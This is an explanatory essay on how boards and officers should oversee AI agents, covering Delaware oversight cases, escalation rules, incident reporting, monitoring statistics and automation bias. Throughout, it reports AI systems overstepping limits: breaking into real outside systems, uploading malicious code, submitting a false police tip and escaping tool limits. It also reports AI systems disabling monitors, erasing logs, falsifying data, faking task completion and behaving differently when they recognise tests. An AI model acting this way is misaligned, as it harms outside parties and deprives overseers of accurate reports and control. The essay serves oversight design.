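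Laster describes five meetings of the audit committee between May 2014 and August 2016, totaling three hours and forty-five minutes. The members went almost ten months without meeting, and then another year. Both times they met again because the annual report was due. At a half-hour meeting in March 2016, managers told them that dealings with a company partly owned by the chief executive were mainly battery sales. Fifteen days later, after the annual report had come out, the members approved $42 million of transactions with that company by signing a document instead of meeting.

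The directors pointed to Kandi's audit committee, internal audit department, code of ethics and outside auditor. Laster called these the "trappings of oversight". He wrote that directors may rely on managers in good faith, but not with "blind deference". The committee's records referred to a new policy on insider deals, but Kandi did not produce it when the shareholder asked, so Laster inferred that the policy had never existed.

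This result is hard to reconcile with the SolarWinds case, in which the directors won although their committees had heard only one briefing on cybersecurity in 26 months. The cases probably differ because Kandi's directors had clear notice. The company had publicly admitted the weakness and promised to repair it, and was bound by reporting rules. An accountable person who has already had one incident with an AI agent is closer to the position of Kandi's directors, and a yearly meeting will look worse for her than it would have before the incident.

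### Teligent's missing slide

Shareholders who sue usually have to work from formal board documents. In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, the company itself, Teligent, sued through an administrator appointed after its bankruptcy, so it could use its managers' emails. Teligent made generic creams and injections in New Jersey and needed FDA approval to sell them. In September 2016, FDA inspectors cited five possible violations at its main laboratory, and the board met less than a week later.

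Before that meeting, the chief executive wrote to the chief scientific officer that the slides did not mention the inspection and probably should. The chief scientific officer disagreed. He thought they needed to tell the board, but that a formal slide would suggest they knew exactly where they were going. He added that they should be "aligned on what we say". The final slides did not mention the inspection. The first discussion of the FDA's findings recorded in the minutes was in November 2017, after a second inspection. In August 2021 inspectors cited fifteen possible violations, and Teligent filed for bankruptcy six weeks later.

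No committee was responsible for FDA compliance. The audit committee met thirty times between 2017 and 2021, but FDA compliance does not appear in its minutes. In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick (2025) wrote, "This is about as close to an utter failure as it gets." The directors argued that managers had told them about the 2016 findings. She answered that this would show only that managers could inform the board when they wanted to.

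McCormick dismissed the red-flag claim because managers had framed whatever the directors heard, so she could not infer that the directors had understood the warnings and ignored them. The lack of a reporting system, which exposed the directors to the reporting-system claim, therefore also protected them from the red-flag claim. In August 2026, a further ruling by McCormick in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* left the reporting-system claim pending. She refused to let the defendants seek a judgment before trial on whether they had "utterly failed" to set up a system, though they may still argue that part of the suit was filed too late.

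### What makes a reporting system work

Judges will not grade a board's system in detail, but McCormick held that they must look for some sign that it works. These cases suggest six features that separate a working system from one that exists only on paper:

- A particular committee or person owns the risk, and the written description of their job names it.
- The risk comes up on fixed dates, even when there is no news.
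- Managers must report certain events and have no power to leave them out.
- Meetings are long enough for people to question what they hear.
- Each unanswered question goes to a named person with a deadline and comes back at the next meeting.
- The minutes record what people heard, asked and decided.

No court has set a minimum number of minutes or meetings, and a board could lack one or two of these features without acting in bad faith. *A Unique Caremark Twist Amidst Bankruptcy*, the law firm Sidley's commentary on Teligent, lists detailed minutes and compulsory escalation among its main lessons. Compulsory escalation probably matters most, because managers at Blue Bell, Boeing and Teligent all had important safety information and were not required to pass it on.

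### The officer's duty to pass warnings up

In January 2023, Laster held in the Court of Chancery that corporate officers owe a duty of oversight (*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, 2023), a question Zurn had not decided for Boeing's officers. Shareholders had sued McDonald's former head of human resources, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Laster reasoned that directors depend on officers for information, so the directors' duty would achieve little if officers had no duty to gather that information and pass it on.

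An officer must make a good-faith effort to set up an information system, and must either deal with red flags or report them to a more senior officer or the board. The duty usually covers only the officer's own area, so a chief financial officer answers for financial reporting but a head of sales does not. As with directors, liability requires bad faith. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, summarises the test as a conscious failure to set up a system or a conscious decision to ignore warnings.

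Laster dismissed the McDonald's suit in March 2023, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). But officers still had a duty of oversight, and McCormick applied it in the Teligent case. She let the case continue against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer, who knew about the FDA's findings and allegedly kept them from the board. She dismissed the claim against the chief financial officer, partly because FDA compliance was not normally a financial matter.

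His dismissal points to a problem for companies that use AI agents, which may not clearly belong to any officer's area. A refund agent could fall under customer operations, finance or information technology, and after a failure each officer could plausibly say the agent was another's responsibility. The company can prevent this by assigning every agent to one officer in writing before anyone switches it on. For systems that modify themselves, Stanford Law School argues that the duty applies to the chief technology officer who designed the system and the chief AI officer who approved its training plan. Its examples of a red flag include an internal report that the system has begun to erase its own logs.

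### From the operator to the board

Suppose a frontier developer has an AI agent running experiments overnight, and the agent turns off a monitoring program that is slowing its work. The operator notices in the morning, turns the monitor back on and mentions it in the team's chat channel. The team lead, who has a deadline on Friday, treats it as a bug. The officer responsible for research safety hears about it two weeks later and decides to wait for a full explanation before telling the board's safety committee. Everyone has behaved more or less reasonably, but the directors still don't know that the agent turned off the monitor.

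| Step | Why news stops there | A rule that keeps it moving |
|---|---|---|
| Operator to team lead | The operator has fixed the fault and considers it closed | Certain events need a written report even after a fix |
| Team lead to responsible officer | A report would delay the team's own project | The operator's report goes to the officer and the team lead at the same time |
| Officer to committee | The officer wants a solution, or a gentler wording, first | The officer has a fixed deadline and must attach the original report |
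| Committee to full board | The committee thinks it has dealt with the matter | The committee reports in writing at every board meeting |

At Blue Bell, Boeing and Teligent, at least some senior executives knew the bad news, but it did not reach the board. These cases may overstate how often bad news gets as far as senior executives, because they were all suits against directors, and lawyers look for warnings that came close to the boardroom. At SolarWinds, news of the password problem apparently never got past the IT team. With an AI agent, news can be lost even earlier, because the operator may never notice what the agent did. If a system has overwritten the records of its own changes, as Stanford Law School warns can happen, managers can't check what it changed and so can't report it.

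The internal deadlines should add up to less time than the law allows, which in New York will be 72 hours. A workable rule might give the operator until the end of the shift, the officer another day to inform the committee's chair, and the chair one more day to decide whether the full board needs to know before its next meeting.

### Routes around management

Anyone in that chain may have a reason to keep quiet, so employees need a second way to report. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous one for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers. The company must give the person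 who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken.

The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share that report with the person accused. Officers still receive the other reports, but they can no longer decide whether the directors see them. The factory manager's warning at Boeing would have reached the board if a similar rule had covered him.

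The law leaves gaps that a company can fill. It does not protect an engineer who runs AI agents all day but has no safety duties. It also covers a narrow range of subjects, so a complaint about an agent that wrongly refuses loans would not qualify. A report that arrives just after a quarterly update may wait three months for the next one. A company can open the channel to all staff and contractors, widen the subjects, and send urgent reports to a director outside management within a day. Even then, people will report only what they notice and dare to write down, so a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety.

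The head of internal audit or safety can also report directly to a board committee and meet its members without other managers present. Kandi made part of this change in 2014, when its head of internal audit began reporting to the audit committee instead of the chief executive, whose family's dealings needed checking. But the committee hardly ever met, so the new reporting line did little good. Outside evaluators can provide another route to the board if their contract lets them write to it directly.

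### Choosing how news travels

Reports can go to the full board or to a committee. If they go to the full board, every director hears the same thing and none can assume that somebody else is dealing with it. But boards have little time. At Boeing's December 2018 meeting, the directors had five minutes for eight "watch items". A committee can spend an afternoon on one incident and recruit members who understand the technology, but other directors may stop thinking about the subject, or the committee's own members may stop attending. For a company that depends on AI agents, the better choice is usually a committee that meets at least quarterly and reports to the full board each time, with the worst incidents going to every director immediately.

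**Scheduled and event-driven reports.** A mission-critical risk needs both scheduled reports and reports triggered by events. If the scheduled report for March does not arrive, someone will ask why. Scheduled reports also show slow trends that no single event would reveal, but they may come months after the harm. An event-driven report arrives much sooner, but if nobody sends it, the people above will not know that it is missing. The scheduled report should therefore list every event-driven report since the previous scheduled report, or state that there were none.

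A manager who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report may be judging their own work, as Teligent's executives were when they discussed the slide. A threshold set in advance removes that decision, and the accountable person can check afterwards whether people followed it. However, nobody can list every way an AI agent might go wrong, and a threshold set too low will send her too many trivial alerts. The safest arrangement is to require a report of every event that meets a threshold and to let anyone report events that don't. The accountable person should approve the thresholds herself and review them regularly, because the managers who send the reports have an interest in setting them high.

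For the head of customer operations, the fixed rule could be to automatically message her and the finance department on any day when more than twenty refunds lack a matching purchase. With this rule, she would probably have heard about the agent's refunds in March instead of June, and finance would have known that she had heard.

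## What a report on AI agents must contain

The automatic message about unmatched refunds covers one danger that somebody anticipated. The head of customer operations also needs a regular report on whatever else the agent does. Her old report was accurate but gave her no reason to restrict the agent or switch it off. An item belongs in the report if it might change one of her decisions.

By that test, a report on AI agents needs at least eight items.

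| Item | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| Which agents are running, with what permissions and under whose name | Whether to approve an agent, narrow its access or withdraw it |
| What the agents can do, according to current tests | Whether controls built for an earlier model are still strong enough |
| What share of their activity the company logs and monitors | How far to trust the rest of the report, and whether to pay for more coverage |
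| Unauthorised actions and near misses | Whether to investigate, restrict the agent or change its instructions |
| Detection lag | Whether the agent may do things that nobody can undo |
| Exceptions to policy | Whether to renew or end each one |
| Unresolved staff objections | Whether to hear the objector before going further |
| Who can stop the system, and how fast | Whether the people on duty have enough authority, and whether the stop works |

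Companies cannot yet produce all of this easily. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, explains many of the reasons. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It collects problems and opinions but does not measure what monitoring costs. Relying on ticket counts is a good example of the "streetlight effect" that some participants warned about, which is the habit of looking wherever data is easiest to find.

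### Which agents are running, and what they can do

An inventory of agents is hard to compile because employers often don't know which AI tools their staff use, especially on personal accounts and devices. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), who propose a legal register for AI agents in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that most organisations now have agents running without approval and that directors are frequently unaware of them, though they cite no survey. The inventory should therefore list any unregistered agents found since the last report and describe the search. If the reports never list any, the officer should ask whether anyone looked.

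Each registered agent needs its own account as well as a named officer. If the refund agent logs in with an employee's password, nobody can separate its refunds from the employee's. Companies can already buy software that gives agents their own identities, but Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. Someone therefore has to record both the responsible person and the grant of authority.

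An agent is harder to identify once it acts outside the company's own systems. Rao and colleagues say agent identifiers are neither standardised nor mature. They cite Chan and colleagues' findings that a hostile user can easily remove a watermark from AI-written text, and that the timestamps in an incident report may reveal who was using an agent even if the agent's identifier doesn't.

The list of permissions should describe what the agent can do to the outside world, such as spending money, deleting records, publishing files or submitting forms. It should also say whether the agent can change its own code or training. Stanford Law School suggests asking managers whether the company could reconstruct those changes later.

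**Current tests.** The report should include test results showing what the agent can do, which may be much more than its permissions allow. These results go out of date whenever the supplier releases a new model. An agent may also behave differently when given the same task twice, so the report should include the number of test runs as well as the results.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise on Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and it had a live internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. If every run carried the same risk, a tester who ran the exercise only five times would have had about a 30% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

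The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so that result does not give the rate for ordinary use. The report should therefore state the model's version, the date of the test and which safeguards were on. Even a test that finds no problems is only partly reassuring, because some models can detect that they are being tested.

### How much of the activity anyone sees

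The report must give the percentage of the agents' actions that the company logs and the percentage that it monitors. The company logs an action if it keeps a record of it, and monitors the action if a person or a program checks that record soon enough to do something about it. The report needs both percentages because a company can log every action but monitor almost none of them.

Neither figure is likely to be 100%. An agent's work may be spread over many machines and suppliers, and Rao and colleagues list fragmented logs among the main obstacles to monitoring. Logs may also contain personal data that the company cannot lawfully share without consent. Human reviewers may not keep up with the agents, and it is hard to hire people who understand the systems well enough to oversee them. Several workshop participants mentioned significant costs, and one concluded that monitoring must become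 cheaper or companies must accept paying more for it.

If there is a gap in monitoring, the report should include the cost of closing it. Otherwise a manager with a tight budget will decide alone whether to close it, and the board won't know there was a decision to make. Stanford Law School argues that a company that leaves out monitoring because it is expensive has made a deliberate choice, and that this makes bad faith easier to argue. That seems too strong as a general rule, because weighing cost against risk is ordinary business judgment. The argument is more convincing when directors learned that a system would become impossible to monitor and approved it anyway.

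### How a count of six can be accurate and misleading

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions in a week, of which 20 are serious and unauthorised. An automatic monitor catches 80% of the serious ones, which is 16. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 harmless actions. The reviewers have time to read 400 of the resulting 1,016 alerts. If they choose at random, they will see about 6 of the real incidents (16 × 400 ÷ 1,016 = 6.3).

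| | Serious and unauthorised | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the agents took | 20 | 999,980 |
| Actions the monitor flagged | 16 | about 1,000 |
| Alerts the reviewers read | about 6 | about 394 |

The officer reports "6 incidents". All six happened and nobody has lied, but the monitor missed four others, and about ten more are in alerts that nobody has read.

A change in the count can also mislead. If the company moves half the reviewers to other work, the rest will read 200 alerts and find about three incidents. The officer can then truthfully tell the board that reported incidents have halved, even if the actual number of incidents has not changed.

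The officer could estimate the true number of incidents much better with three more numbers: how many alerts there were, how many the reviewers read and what share of serious actions the monitor catches. Six incidents in 400 alerts suggest about 15 in all 1,016. If the monitor catches 80% of serious actions, there were about 19 in total. This estimate is rough because six is a small number, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 10 to 36. The board would still learn far more from "probably about 19, and we read 39% of the alerts" than from "6 incidents".

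The officer can also use these numbers to decide what to pay for. A monitor that caught every serious action but raised just as many false alarms would increase the number found only from six to eight, because the reviewers would still read only 400 alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.03% would leave about 316 alerts, so the reviewers could read them all and would find all 16 incidents among them. The company could also hire more reviewers. If an alert takes six minutes to read, one person can read 400 in a 40-hour week, and the current queue needs about two and a half people.

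Reviewers usually start with the alerts that look worst. They will probably find more than six incidents that way, but the officer can't use the result to estimate how many are in the unread alerts, which are likely to be milder. One compromise is to read the worst 300 and another 100 chosen at random from the rest.

The monitor's 80% catch rate is the hardest of these numbers to establish. Someone has to test the monitor on actions whose correct classification is already known, and Rao and colleagues found that such data is often late, expensive or unavailable. A company can stage harmless imitations of serious violations and count how many the monitor flags, but the result may not hold for kinds of violation that nobody thought to imitate.

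### What a clean audit can rule out

A random audit can find violations that the monitor misses. Suppose auditors pick 3,000 of the week's actions at random, examine each one and find nothing wrong. If 1 in 1,000 actions were violations, the chance of that result would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, and it would be smaller if the rate were higher. So the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that after *n* random checks that find nothing, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

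For agents that take a million actions a week, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 serious unauthorised actions a week. The true rate in the example is 1 in 50,000, or 20 a week, and an audit of 3,000 actions would miss all 20 about 94% of the time. To show that the rate was no higher than that, the auditors would have to check 150,000 actions and find no serious unauthorised ones. At a minute per action, that would take more than 60 people a full working week.

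Audits are far more useful when they focus on dangerous actions. Perhaps only 10,000 of the million actions submit anything to an outside website. If the auditors check 3,000 of those and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that there were fewer than ten violations of that kind in the week. This holds only if the auditors can recognise a violation and the log includes every submission.

A search for incidents can miss some if it leaves out relevant records, as Anthropic learned in 2026. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test, from runs in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used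 an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and that this search missed some. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four serious incidents and no others.

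The second search is much stronger evidence than the first, but it doesn't show that there were no other incidents. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four known ones. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so a search that finds them might miss incidents of a different kind.

### The false murder tip

Anthropic's detection lag, the delay before it learned what the model had done, was about seven months for the fourth hacking incident. A case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 did less damage but shows more clearly where in the process delays can occur.

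On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, as it had been assigned to do. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders, although it had none.

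According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. The model had sent it 81 days earlier, and the police had not known about it. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators. The spam label prevented any harm, but Anthropic had nothing to do with the label.

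Anthropic told the police about the false tip 81 days after its model sent it. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip only after more than two months. If so, Anthropic told the police less than three weeks after finding out, and faster detection would have saved much more time than a faster rule for notifying outsiders.

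Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

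Anthropic also cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably caught such behaviour, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic said the new tools blocked every case it had described. That is encouraging, though tools that block known cases may still miss new ones. The company was also changing its training to make the behaviour less likely.

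Rijo points out that the company did not publish how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had reviewed or in what share of runs the behaviour appeared. A board would need all three numbers to tell whether Claude had misbehaved in one run in a hundred or one in a million, and whether the problem was growing.

#### Which item would have shortened the delay

Reporting the share of activity that the company monitors would probably have helped most. Anthropic began its review in July with hacking tests, in which the models were not supposed to have internet access. It only later included runs in which models were deliberately given access, as Haiku apparently was. A July report that gave monitoring coverage for each kind of run might have exposed the gap while the tip was still recent. The list of permissions would have made the gap look more urgent by showing that a model could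 submit forms on real websites chosen at random.

Real-time monitoring can nearly eliminate detection lag if it covers the right actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into types, that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. As described, it might not have stopped the false tip, because Haiku was supposed to be using the web. Requiring human approval before the model submitted any form would have stopped the tip, but it would also have slowed the work.

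A report should break detection lag into the time it takes for an action to trigger an alert, for someone to read the alert, and for that person to inform the accountable person, because these delays have different remedies. In the worked example, 616 alerts go unread every week, and a better monitor alone would not get them read.

The report should give both the typical and the longest lag between an incident and its discovery. Both figures cover only discovered incidents, so they can get worse when detection improves. When Anthropic found the January incident in August, its longest known lag rose to seven months, even though the company knew more about its incidents than it had in July. An officer whose bonus depends on a short average lag therefore has a reason not to search old records.

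Lag also determines how much harm can build up. If the agents in the worked example took 20 serious unauthorised actions a week and nobody noticed for 81 days, they would take about 230 in that time. The accountable person might accept that for refunds the company can recover, but not for files it can't restore. She should not let an agent do anything irreversible until someone can catch a mistake before it takes effect.

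### Near misses, exceptions and objections

A company can lower its incident count by changing what counts as an incident. Rao and colleagues found that the term "AI incident" has no settled definition and that public databases each use their own criteria. The simplest definition is any action outside the agent's written permissions, whether or not it did harm. A near miss, such as the false tip, is an unauthorised action that did no harm because of a safeguard or luck. For each serious case, the report should describe both what happened and what could have happened, since a rating based only on actual harm would have placed the tip among the least serious incidents.

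The definition should not depend on whether the agent appeared to know that it was doing wrong. SecurityWeek reports that in the January incident, 87% of the model's recorded reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else. A monitor looking for signs of guilty intent would therefore have found very little.

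The report should list all of each system's exceptions to policy together, so that someone can see which combinations are dangerous. Each entry should give the reason for the exception, the name of the person who granted it and an end date. Exceptions often have good reasons. Anthropic's hacking tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards, as such tests normally do, so that the testers could see what the models were capable of. But in the four incidents, a set-up mistake also connected the models to the internet, and the missing safeguards would have mattered much less without that connection.

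The report should quote unresolved staff objections in the objector's own words, because the manager they disagree with may soften them in a summary. It should give the date of each objection and the reply. An objection should stay in the report until the objector accepts the answer or someone senior to the manager overrules it in writing. At Boeing, a rule like this would have kept the factory manager's warning, and the reply he got, in front of the responsible officer.

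### Who can stop the system, and how fast

According to SecurityWeek, the session in the January incident ended only when the model used up its computing budget. Such a limit is a useful last resort, but nobody had decided to stop the attack at that point.

An AI agent can do harm within an hour. In one of the incidents disclosed in July, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library from which programmers download code. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One of those systems belonged to a security company, where the code stole credentials and reached more of the company's infrastructure.

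Stopping the model would not have removed the package from the library. The report should therefore say how long it takes to stop the agent and how long it takes to withdraw or contain what it has already released. Both times should come from a recent drill, preferably one held at night. The report should also name the people who can order a stop, including a deputy for each shift, and say whether they need anyone's permission. The organisation chart may not show that an operator needs a vice-president's approval to stop an agent at 3 a.m.

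### What the operator, the officer and the board each need

The operator needs details of individual actions while there is still time to intervene. The responsible officer needs enough detail to compare teams and find the cause of a problem. The board needs to know whether the officer has the agents under control and which decisions only the board can make.

| | Operator | Responsible officer | Board or its committee |
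|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Continuously | Weekly, and at once for serious events | Quarterly, and at once for the worst events |
| Agents and permissions | What this agent may do now | Full list, with changes and unregistered agents | Number of agents with irreversible powers, and who answers for them |
| Tests | Known weaknesses of this model | Results, number of runs and safeguards in use | New abilities that existing controls may not contain |
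| Monitoring | Alerts, and any failure of the log | Share of actions logged and monitored, and alerts left unread | Largest gaps, and the price of closing them |
| Incidents and lag | The action itself and its log | Counts with totals, causes and each part of the lag | Estimated true number, worst cases and longest lag |
| Exceptions and objections | Exceptions that apply today, and how to object | All of them, with dates and replies | Overdue exceptions, dangerous combinations and serious objections |
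| Stopping | A control that works without permission | Results of drills | Whether the stop is fast enough for the worst case |

If the board received everything on the officer's list, its members would probably miss what mattered. But the person or AI system that decides what to leave out can also leave out bad news. The board should decide what its own report must contain and be able to ask for the officer's version at any time. It should also decide in advance which events count as red flags that require a response.

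A small operation can manage with much less. For one refund agent, the head of customer operations could get a one-page report with the most the agent can refund without approval, the share of refunds that someone checked against purchases, the number that didn't match, how long the oldest error went unnoticed, and who can suspend refunds at the weekend.

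## Checking the reports and the person who reads them

The head of customer operations could get her one-page report every week and still not know what the refund agent is doing. The report might be wrong, for instance because the program that matches refunds to purchases ignores gift cards, or she might skim an accurate report between meetings and approve whatever it recommends. Correcting the program would not make her read more carefully.

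### When AI decides what the report contains

Companies increasingly use AI to look for fraud, security breaches and violations of the law, and to sort complaints from staff. The law professor Pierluigi Matera points out in *Algorithmic Oversight* that these tools affect which risks people hear about. At Boeing and Teligent, executives knew the bad news and did not pass it on. If a program gives an employee's complaint a low score, perhaps nobody will read it, and executives will not know about it at all.

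Matera argues that the legal standard is still bad faith, and that directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that never appeared. But if they rely on an AI tool to keep them informed, a judge may ask what they did to find out whether it worked. They don't need to understand how it works internally. Matera recommends that boards put a manager in charge of the tool, get regular reports on it, review its performance periodically and give staff a way to report when it gets worse. His longer post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that directors may need records to prove they took these steps, including the company's tests of the tool and minutes showing a real discussion.

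He also warns that the tool itself may be failing if the number of alerts drops or stays oddly steady, or if its results conflict with outside evidence such as a regulator's inquiries. Suppose the retailer's monitor finds no unmatched refunds in a month when the finance department finds forty. Someone who knew of that mismatch and kept trusting the monitor would be in a much weaker position than someone who had never heard of it.

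Matera is probably right about the standard, but courts may demand less proof than his list suggests. He treats *Stone v. Ritter* as a case about failing to respond to repeated violations, yet the directors won, and no warnings had reached them. The SolarWinds directors avoided liability with two committees and one briefing. A board that approved a monitoring tool and asked for a yearly review would probably avoid it too, even if the review was poor. His list is more useful for finding out what is going on than for merely avoiding liability.

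AI can also filter a report after it leaves the monitor. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes directors using AI tools to get through their board papers and even to draft the challenging questions they will ask. News of an incident might therefore have to pass through three AI summaries, of the logs, the officer's report and the board papers, before it reaches a director. If each summary kept the news nine times out of ten, it would reach the director about 73% of the time (0.9³). As an inexpensive safeguard, someone can compare a few randomly chosen original incident reports with the final summary.

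An agent's account of its own work needs checking as well. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported in November 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, like other models, sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks or denied what it had done. The head of customer operations should therefore take her refund figures from payment records that the agent cannot edit, even if the agent writes a good summary.

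### What a good test result is worth

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so an accurate report of a test result can still mislead. In September 2026, Apollo Research tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36%. An officer could truthfully tell the board that this misbehaviour had fallen by more than 99%.

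However, 41–51% of Astra's samples included a statement that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days with the model. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment "either way".

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it treats as real and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises half the tests, testers will measure a rate of 1%. If a later version recognises all of them, they will measure zero, even though the model's behaviour in real use has not improved.

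Astra said it recognised some of the tests, but that can't easily explain the whole fall from 36%. If it had still misbehaved at the old rate in the other half or so of the samples, Apollo would have measured roughly 18–21%, assuming the same level of awareness in that particular test. So either Astra really was less inclined to falsify labels or it recognised many more tests than it said, and a board can't tell which from the 0.17%.

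A related problem arose in October with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. The model misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors, but it also mentioned much more often that it was being tested, which lowered Apollo's confidence in the improvement. When Apollo asked the model whether it was in an evaluation, the model wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" in its reasoning. Monitors often check a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but that reasoning is weaker evidence if the model writes it for an audience.

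Real use can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff limited access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it wrote new tests and added monitoring that followed whole sequences of actions.

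Tests are still worth running, because a model that misbehaves even when it may have detected the test has a serious problem. But a report should include more than "passed". Next to each result, it should list how often the model mentioned being tested, how long the testers had, and what monitoring of real use found in the same period. If test results improve but the record of incidents in real use does not, the accountable person should trust the incident record over the tests.

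### How well people supervise AI

An accurate report helps only if its reader is willing to disagree with the AI. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to sort breast scans into standard categories and showed them a suggestion for each scan, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the ten practice scans but wrong for twelve of the forty that followed. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82% to 46%.

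In a more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors, who were free to ignore the advice and use other sources, scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped, but the training clearly did not stop the planted errors from misleading doctors.

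Both experiments were small, and diagnosing a patient is different from reading a quarterly report. Approving an agent's actions one by one is more like diagnosis. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. That suggests approval by habit, but it may also be that most requests are harmless. To find out, a company needs to know what share of bad requests people approve.

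Experience may change how people supervise as well as how much. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking every step and begun watching for problems, which is a reasonable way to supervise an agent if its mistakes are easy to undo.

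The time a person spends on each decision can show that no real review took place. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims that software had selected, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a medical file that quickly. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account. An officer can do the same calculation for any team. An operator who approves 600 actions in an eight-hour shift has at most 48 seconds for each, which may be plenty of time to review a small refund but far too little to review a change to a security system.

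### What European law requires of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires certain abilities of the people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. In the refund example, the head of customer operations would need to understand what the agent's figures leave out and be able to suspend refunds without asking the sales director.

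Article 26 also requires organisations to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum could be too short for an investigation, since Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its hacking incidents.

Both articles were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as lifts.

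Many AI agents will fall outside these rules because agents that do things like issue refunds or run a laboratory's experiments would not usually count as high-risk. Being aware of automation bias, as the rules require, may also not be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had been taught about the weaknesses of AI. But competence and authority are sensible conditions for any accountable person. If she lacks either, the company should change her job or name somebody else.

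### Experts, and the right to rely on them

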